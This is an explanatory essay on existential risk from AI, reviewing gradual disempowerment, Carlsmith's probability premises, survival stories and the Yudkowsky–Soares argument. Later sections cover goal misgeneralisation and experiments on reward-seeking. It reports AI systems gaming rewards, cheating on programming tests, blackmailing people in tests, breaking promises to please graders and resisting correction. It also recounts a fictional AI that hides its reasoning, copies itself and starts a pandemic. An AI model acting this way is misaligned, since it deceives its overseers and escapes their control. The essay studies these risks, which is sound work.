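The second step matters most because it describes a protection that people rarely notice. Businesses make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Governments that depend on taxes from their citizens have a similar reason to keep them educated and productive. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lives on the profits of AI.

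Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only shift the problem. Citizens would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them. Any country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might also fall behind countries that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment *relative* when people remain prosperous but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing, and *absolute* when people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe only on a definition that gives enough weight to self-government. Neither form requires an AI system to seek power or disobey anyone, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every system did its job properly.

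### Whether people would let it happen

The main objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise cause an upheaval before AI does. Jedlička argues that a smooth decline is improbable, but doesn't claim that the future would be safe, since the upheaval could be violent.

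*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, adds that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances, as a good lawyer does for a client. The post also suggests that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they appear, whereas they might notice the danger of a sudden takeover too late.

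This is a serious objection because slow change gives people time to act. It is less convincing if the warning signs become clear only after people have lost their bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) expresses the problem as a condition. Institutions can protect people only while

D + C > S

where D is how much AI depends on people, C is what a conflict would cost the AI, and S is the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 10% of all resources. If AI would lose 8% without their help and another 5% in a conflict, the total is 13% and the arrangement holds. If automation reduces the first figure to 2%, the total falls to 7% and it doesn't. The paper assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it always wants more resources, and concedes that this may be false. An AI system with modest wants could leave people alone.

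Kulveit and colleagues explain well how people could gradually lose influence, but they explain less well why people could never recover it. The main question is whether people act while the economy and the state still need them.

### Tracing a route to its end

The Sienickis propose a *pathway-and-barrier* approach, in which they break each route into stages and consider what could stop it at each one. For a sudden disaster, AI must do something harmful, the harm must spread, attempts to intervene must fail, and the survivors must be unable to recover. Every stage needs its own evidence. For gradual disempowerment, authority must pass to AI, and people must lose meaningful influence and the means of getting it back.

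The total risk therefore has two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three of the Sienickis' end states if a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 20% and Q is 90%. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to one of the end states is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total risk is 5%. Better recovery plans would reduce the 2% but might not affect the 3%, and an assessment that considered only disasters would miss more than half of the risk.

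Existing systems can provide evidence about the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots. It argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before competing with AI agents acting alone. Signs that users are giving up their own judgement would be relevant to gradual disempowerment, but would not show that whole societies were losing control or that the loss was permanent.

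The table lists signs that a route is becoming more plausible. The economic measures are among those that Kulveit and colleagues propose, and the signs for the deliberate extinction route draw on RAND's four requirements.

| End state | Route | Who or what acts | What would count as early evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A misaligned system acts on its own | One AI system, or several working together | Systems gain control of critical infrastructure, hide their actions and can run without human support |
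| Extinction | Misuse | A state, an institution or a small group | AI lets a few people do serious harm that once required large expert teams |
| Extinction | Many small transfers of decisions | Companies and governments, with no one intending the result | Food, land and energy become less affordable for people while the economy grows |
| Collapse without recovery | Disruptions accumulate until a shock | Many AI systems and the people who use them | Failures spread between sectors, and each recovery is slower and less complete |
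| Permanent disempowerment | A misaligned system acts on its own | One AI system, or several working together | Systems acquire resources without permission and prevent people from correcting them |
| Permanent disempowerment | Many small transfers of decisions | Companies, governments and consumers | AI's share of the economy rises, AI makes more major corporate decisions, and attempts to reverse this fail |
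| Lasting rule by a few | Misuse | A ruler, a company or a small group | AI replaces soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and answers only to a few people |

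## Setting out the argument as premises and combining their probabilities

A route from AI to catastrophe is a chain of steps, and all of them have to happen. Listing the steps as premises shows where two people disagree and how much the disagreement matters. To combine the premises, multiply their probabilities, judging each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

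Suppose there is a 50% chance that a friend will visit on Saturday, and an 80% chance that she will stay for dinner if she comes. The overall chance that she will stay for dinner is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%. Multiplying the 50% by this overall chance, instead of by the 80%, would count the doubt about her visit twice and give 20%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Power-seeking is central to the argument because it would make an accident much harder to contain. Nuclear contamination spreads passively, whereas a capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it.

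The short names in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the argument. The probabilities are Carlsmith's from 2021.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
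| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
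| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has some doubt about the incentives to build planning agents, because collections of specialised tools might do work that seems to need one. Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40%, despite expecting perfect alignment to be very hard. This is because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it will meet, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before release. But a system might pretend to be safe, or a company might release one it has doubts about because its competitors are doing the same.

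The fourth premise requires damage of about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, which would give people a chance to respond. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, the world might still prevent the disempowerment of everyone, so the fifth premise also gets 40%. Multiplying all six figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises.

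These numbers are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the combined probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If each of the six premises had a probability of 90%, the combined probability would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For it to exceed 90%, the premises would have to average more than 98%.

AI agents have improved so much since 2021 that the premises about possibility and incentives now look much more likely. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives a combined probability of about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what happens once people can build such systems.

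Carlsmith also gives a shorter version of the argument, with three premises: such systems are possible, aligning them is much harder than making them attractive to deploy, and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigns these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, assigns them 85%, 95% and 95%, which give about 77%. If the first premise is true, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is 7% and Soares's is 90%. The estimates differ partly because Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people would seldom get the warning that Carlsmith expects.

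### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. The paper describes four main ways humanity could survive, called survival stories, and raises difficulties for each.

**AI stops improving.** The science might be too hard, although AI systems could help to design better ones. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. Some sceptics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for decades, but their argument covers a few thousand years.

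**People ban it.** Governments would have to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and no government has banned everything that causes it. Soares expects people to waste any warning, and points out that COVID-19 didn't lead to a ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith replies that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island changed how people treated nuclear power, and that a rogue AI killing 50 million people could lead to research bans.

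If accidents lead to bans, preventing an accident can also prevent a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety tool that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They recommend preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

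**The AI's goals are safe.** An AI system could be safe without caring about people, as long as it had no reason to destroy them. It might be interested only in mathematics, for example. But companies want AI workers that put their own interests ahead of their competitors', and AI systems could also compete with people for resources or resist their control. Even if a superintelligence flew off into space and left everyone alone, its makers would probably build another that stayed and worked.

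**Oversight works.** People might reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them. But every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a supervisor's attention or an off switch, and small risks add up. If the risk of a fatal failure is 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 4% by 2070 and about 95% over 3,000 years. This assumes that the annual risk never falls. Cappelen and colleagues think AI will keep gaining abilities that existing safeguards can't handle, at least for a while. That is plausible during rapid progress, but much harder to predict for the next three millennia.

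Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If that chance is 90%, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The table shows these and other examples from the paper, with the chance that each story *succeeds* if the earlier ones have failed.

| Imagined person | AI stops improving | People ban it | Its goals are safe | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
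|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, and by 9⁴ = 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The paper mistakenly applies the factor of 6,561 to the chance of survival. The optimist's probability of survival is only about three times the pessimist's, at 99.99% against 34%.

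Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They note that someone who gives an 80% chance that one of the first two stories is true needs to be 75% confident that one of the other two is true to bring the risk down to 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Some people would readily accept both figures, so the calculation requires optimists to state how confident they are but doesn't show that they are wrong.

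Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6% measure different things. Carlsmith's estimate covers the years to 2070 and includes permanent disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead, and count humanity as surviving if AI governs the world but leaves people free to run their own lives.

### Catastrophe as the default

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a much stronger claim. If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, the book argues, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives a clear summary of the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

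1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligence. Companies expect to profit from it, AI can speed up the research, and no law of physics forbids it.
2. Developers grow AI systems through training, and nobody can look at billions of weights and work out what a system will do.
3. Training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants things. A chess program defends its pieces and lays traps, so in this limited sense it wants to win.
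4. The system's wants won't match its makers' intentions. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream.
5. Whatever the system wants, keeping people alive is unlikely to be the best way to get it.
6. A superintelligence would win any conflict, because it could think much faster than people, copy itself within minutes and invent weapons that nobody had foreseen.
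7. People get only one try. Alignment methods have to be tested on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then work the first time on one that can.

The third step answers a common objection. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised it in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, arguing that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes such arguments as the bottom layer of a debate in which every reply has its own reply. Gowers still hasn't settled on an answer, but he found the book better than its reviews had suggested.

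Yudkowsky and Soares treat catastrophe as the default because they think that very few of the goals a system could end up with are compatible with human survival, and that developers will fail to give it one of those goals unless they know how. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on predicting which goal a superintelligence would have, just as someone can expect a lottery ticket to lose without predicting the winning numbers.

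### Objections and replies

The lottery comparison works only if training picks goals more or less at random. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argues that training doesn't do this. It gives the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most of the imaginable motives may be sinister, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. The paper also rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the model directly. The paper instead compares training to bringing up a child, whose values are much easier to predict.

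In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively. They take these as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human. One reader answers that this hardly matters, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be disastrous too. The reader is right that the argument doesn't depend on the motives being alien. It would be enough for a system to pursue, without restraint, a goal that conflicts with human survival.

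Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory can't be tested, because it predicts disaster only from systems that don't yet exist and explains away the good behaviour of existing ones. Another reader replies that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so anyone who demands examples now would miss them. A danger can be real before anyone can observe it, but the lack of a test should make people less sure that it is there.

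The other main dispute is over the claim that there is only one try. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, argues that this claim depends on *fast takeoff*, a sudden jump from AI that is weaker than people to AI that is far stronger, which the book hardly defends. If progress is more gradual, each generation of AI can teach researchers something about the next. Yudkowsky told Collier that the argument doesn't depend on fast takeoff. The book's supplement makes a similar point with an analogy to dragons, whose speed of growth matters little if they all turn on their owners once mature.

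Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. AI systems may spend years in this middle range, and people could correct many problems during that time.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there must be a first system capable of overpowering everyone, however slowly it arrives. But slower progress makes the last safe system more like the first dangerous one, so researchers can learn more about the dangerous one by testing the safe one. A system that was waiting until it could overpower everyone could still pass every test, so whether researchers can detect that kind of deception matters more than how many tries they get.

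Kraus adds that intelligence isn't the same as power. The book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which hides its reasoning, steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. At each stage, better security or a second AI system watching the first might have stopped it. Kraus also finds it implausible that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, while its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI laws. Real AI companies already have to comply with laws such as Europe's AI Act, which makes the story less realistic, though precautions can still fail.

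AI might also help solve the alignment problem before it becomes deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system clever enough to do this would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a system clever enough to contribute useful ideas but safe enough to work with. Nobody has shown that such a system will exist, but Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain of their book's conclusion only if it won't.

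### Steps that depend on one another

The multiplication rule is correct, but it is easy to apply it to the wrong probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives a well-known example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages, with at best a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Whatever had helped Trump through the early stages was likely to help him in the later ones.

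The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose an argument has three steps and everything depends on whether alignment is hard. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely will give each step 50% when considering it alone, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. The true total is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

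or nearly three times as much. The multiplication rule gives this answer too if the later figures are right. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance and the third has 89%.

Carlsmith's figures are meant to allow for this, but it is hard to imagine a surprising event and revise one's beliefs as much as if it had happened. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith suggested that rapid AI progress or general incompetence in society could link several premises, and considered raising the figure for disempowerment. Other premises may be largely unrelated. For example, how hard alignment is doesn't obviously depend on how soon powerful AI arrives.

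Linked failures also matter for the survival stories. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail 1% of the time. If both rely on the same faulty method of reading a system's intentions, they may fail together 10% of the time.

### How many steps, and how many routes

People tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure, so the number of steps can largely determine the final probability. If every step gets 50%, three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and suspects that the format produced it. Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5%, but this is weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

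Long chains can make survival look unlikely too. Soares imagines someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises the related concern that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach lasting safety, biases risk estimates downwards.

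Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, and that some arguments really do have many steps. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, is very unlikely however anyone describes it. A good list of premises therefore includes only what has to happen. A useful check is to write out the steps to survival with equal care and see whether the probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%.

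An argument's premises can also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's total is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total also excludes people using obedient AI to seize power, and gradual disempowerment in which no system seeks power. Quoting it as the whole existential risk from AI is therefore a mistake.

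Adding routes can lead to the opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. If five routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, rather than the 50% given by adding them. If all five depend on the same failure of alignment and always happen together, the chance is only 10%.

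### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues ask sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, since stories of survival can be as speculative as stories of destruction. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason magazine's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, instead puts the burden of proof on those who predict destruction, because an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. Each approach makes its opponents' position look weak, because nobody can prove what a superintelligence would do.

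But failing to prove that humanity will survive advanced AI, or that it won't, doesn't make the opposite outcome likely. An estimate of the risk has to weigh the evidence for both outcomes, whichever side began the argument. The burden of proof matters more for deciding what to allow. A regulator can require a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe without believing that it is probably poisonous, and could ask the same of an AI company.

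## Judging whether AI systems will have goals their makers did not intend

Training has produced systems with the wrong goal many times in small experiments. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how hard this will be to prevent in very capable systems, and researchers who study deceptive AI still treat the question as open. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists "Will future models have misaligned preferences by default?" among the organisation's central questions.

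A system can end up with an unintended goal in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing but the system still learns a different goal.

### When the reward is wrong

The specification problem develops in four steps:

1. People want something, such as a well-watered garden.
2. They can't measure it exactly, so they choose a stand-in that usually goes with it, such as how few dry tomatoes a gardening robot sees.
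3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour improves the stand-in.
4. Some behaviour improves the stand-in without giving people what they want, and training strengthens that too.

Thorstad recounts a 2017 example from the AI researcher Jan Leike and colleagues. Their agent earned reward for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

For example, suppose the garden has ten tomatoes, and the agent loses a point each minute for every dry one it sees.

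| What the agent does for an hour | Tomatoes that are dry | Dry tomatoes it sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | −600 |
| Waters steadily | 2 on average | 2 on average | −120 |
| Takes a minute to fetch a bucket, then wears it | 10 | 10 for one minute, then 0 | −10 |

Early in training, the agent acts partly at random. If it happens to put the bucket on, its score jumps, and training makes that action more likely. The agent doesn't need to plan to cheat or know what a bucket is for this to happen. Training is unlikely to favor better gardening instead, because even an agent that averaged only half a dry tomato at a time would lose 30 points an hour.

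The developers could subtract points for wearing a bucket, but the agent might then learn to face the wall, because each correction removes only a trick that somebody has already noticed. Thorstad also describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

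*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent moves through mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the opposite ratio.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of its time trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

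*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a later version of the experiment that shows the cause clearly. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests, and the two earn nearly the same reward. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, collecting seven of the keys wastes time, and the two agents behave very differently.

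The tomato agent's developers could have improved its behavior by writing a better reward. The maze agent's reward was already correct, so rewriting it would not have helped. Its developers needed to train it in mazes where collecting more keys did not mean opening more chests.

A similar remedy worked in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained on this version learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the researchers instead scattered the training coins over only the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

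These agents were tiny and knew nothing about keys or coins except what the game had taught them. The problem remains, but researchers are getting better at studying it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks and observed the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that the most noticeable features of a task largely determine which goal an agent carries into a new task. If that holds for larger systems, developers may be able to predict some mistakes.

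### Whether intelligence would correct a bad goal

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any *final goal*, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else. On this view, even a very intelligent system will not necessarily see that its goal is foolish and drop it. As a small-scale example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will look for ways to lose as skilfully as it once looked for checkmate.

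The thesis is about what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, that intelligent systems tend to be malicious, or that training can't produce good goals. Someone can accept it and still expect AI to turn out well, as long as they base that expectation on how developers train AI and not on how intelligent it will be.

Critics object that general intelligence includes the ability to think about what is worth wanting. People abandon ambitions after reflecting on them, and a system better than people at every intellectual task should be better at reflection too. If there are moral facts, and nobody can fully understand them without being moved by them, a superintelligence could not keep pursuing a goal regardless of whether it was right.

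Defenders of the thesis reply that reflecting on a goal means weighing it against other goals. A gambler may quit because he also cares about his family, but a system with only one goal would have nothing to weigh it against. Philosophers haven't settled whether moral knowledge can motivate by itself, so developers would be unwise to assume that it can.

Still, a language model gets its knowledge and its dispositions from the same training, so the two may be linked in practice even if they could in principle vary independently. Experiments on real models are therefore more informative than the thesis.

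### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025, researchers found that teaching a model one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing computer code with security holes, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Such models gave harmful advice, behaved deceptively or sabotaged safety research. One explanation is that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and the narrow training brings out a harmful one, which then shapes its behaviour in other situations too.

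Nobody in these cases intended to produce a generally hostile model, and a literal reading of the training task doesn't explain the hostility either. Developers therefore can't assume that a flaw in one part of training will affect only the behavior trained there.

The same mechanism might also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, using realistic conversations they wrote to call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one, a warehouse director expecting an important visitor wants brighter lights on 620 working robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids a risky software update to the whole fleet.

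They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one with ordinary training by reward and the other with 95% ordinary training and 5% training on these conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and good behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

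In another experiment, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model became less deceptive and less likely to cheat on programming tasks. When Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained a model to give bad medical advice, its earlier training in good behaviour limited the damage.

A small amount of good training improved results on many safety tests, which is evidence against the view that training picks goals more or less at random. But a model's scores on different tests were only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.1 (1 would be a perfect match). If there is a general trait of good character, existing tests measure it only weakly. A model that had learned to please whoever was grading it might also have improved on many of these tests.

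### Whether models work for their graders

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers. It normally rewards what the developers want, so a model that tries to get high scores looks just like one that tries to do what they intend. This is the keys-and-chests problem again, with high scores in place of the keys. To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers need a situation in which the highest-scoring answer is not the one the developers want.

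Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such situations by changing what models believe. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. The styles are equally good.
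2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the code they write.

If the copies write in opposite styles, each matching what it thinks the grader likes, the model is *reward-seeking*. The swap matters because early trials described only one party's preference. The models assumed that everyone else shared it, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please.

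They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one run of training by reward, which included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of programming task, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the conflict in the documents was instead between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the results changed comparatively little. The later versions had therefore not just become more easily swayed by documents in general.

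After testing coding style, the researchers tested honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool that the model needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
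|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% is not evidence that the documents made an honest model dishonest. The 9% is more striking, because a model that usually lied became mostly honest once it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that the company's leadership did not.

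Deliberately rewarding a model for cheating strengthens the effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two models to pass programming tests by altering the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

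Signs of the same tendency appear outside this experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Opus 4.8 model showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the trend was mixed on two of the four main kinds of programming task. It also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their method working, and they warn that failing to find reward-seeking in a new model may only reflect a poor setup. The Olmo result is still a reason not to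 assume that all training by reward produces reward-seekers.

### Why some traits spread during training

On 3 December 2026, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the framework as a way to test arguments that people have so far made mostly in words.

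The basic idea resembles natural selection, in which a gene's spread depends on how common it already is and how much it helps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar approach and gives a simple formula. In each batch of training, the weight behind a trait (on a logarithmic scale) grows by

k × π × A

where π is the share of answers that show the trait, A is how far those answers score above the average, and k is a constant that depends on the training method.

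Suppose half of a model's answers include a summary, which raises the score by 0.1, and 1% involve reading the grading program to find out what it checks, which raises the score by 1. Leaving k aside, the summaries gain 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per batch, and reading the program gains 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The summaries spread five times as fast, although they help only a tenth as much. If reading the program reaches 20% of answers and still helps as much, it will gain 0.2 per batch and spread faster than the summaries. A rare strategy can thus go almost unnoticed for much of training and then spread quickly.

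The Beam report found that a model's behaviour before training by reward helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that traits can become much more or less common during that training. A developer who runs safety tests only beforehand could miss these changes.

Apollo Research and its co-authors predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind is rewarded on 1% of tasks, whereas working out what the grader wants and supplying it could earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

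Variety fixed the problem in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the end of the level lost reward once the coin was moved. Varying the tasks cannot expose a model that pleases its grader in the same way, since the grader decides the reward in every task. Varied training may therefore remove crude mistakes about the goal while encouraging one that is much harder to detect. This is still a prediction. The o3 experiment did not test it, because it measured how reward-seeking changed with the amount of training rather than its variety.

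### Whether understanding people is enough

Many classic examples of misalignment involve a machine that takes its instructions too literally. Stuart Russell, for instance, imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad, drawing on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that such stories no longer fit the technology. The tomato agent had only a score to guide it, whereas a language model has learned from text about nearly every area of human life and can usually tell what people mean.

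Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, by then an old model. It refused to infect anyone, explaining that curing cancer was meant to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests. Thorstad concludes that as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations, their mistakes about goals should become rarer and less extreme, as they do in people.

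The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without acting on it. A salesman on commission may know which phone a customer needs and still recommend a more expensive one. Training by reward works like the commission because it strengthens whatever earns a high score. A good understanding of people also helps a model predict what its grader will approve.

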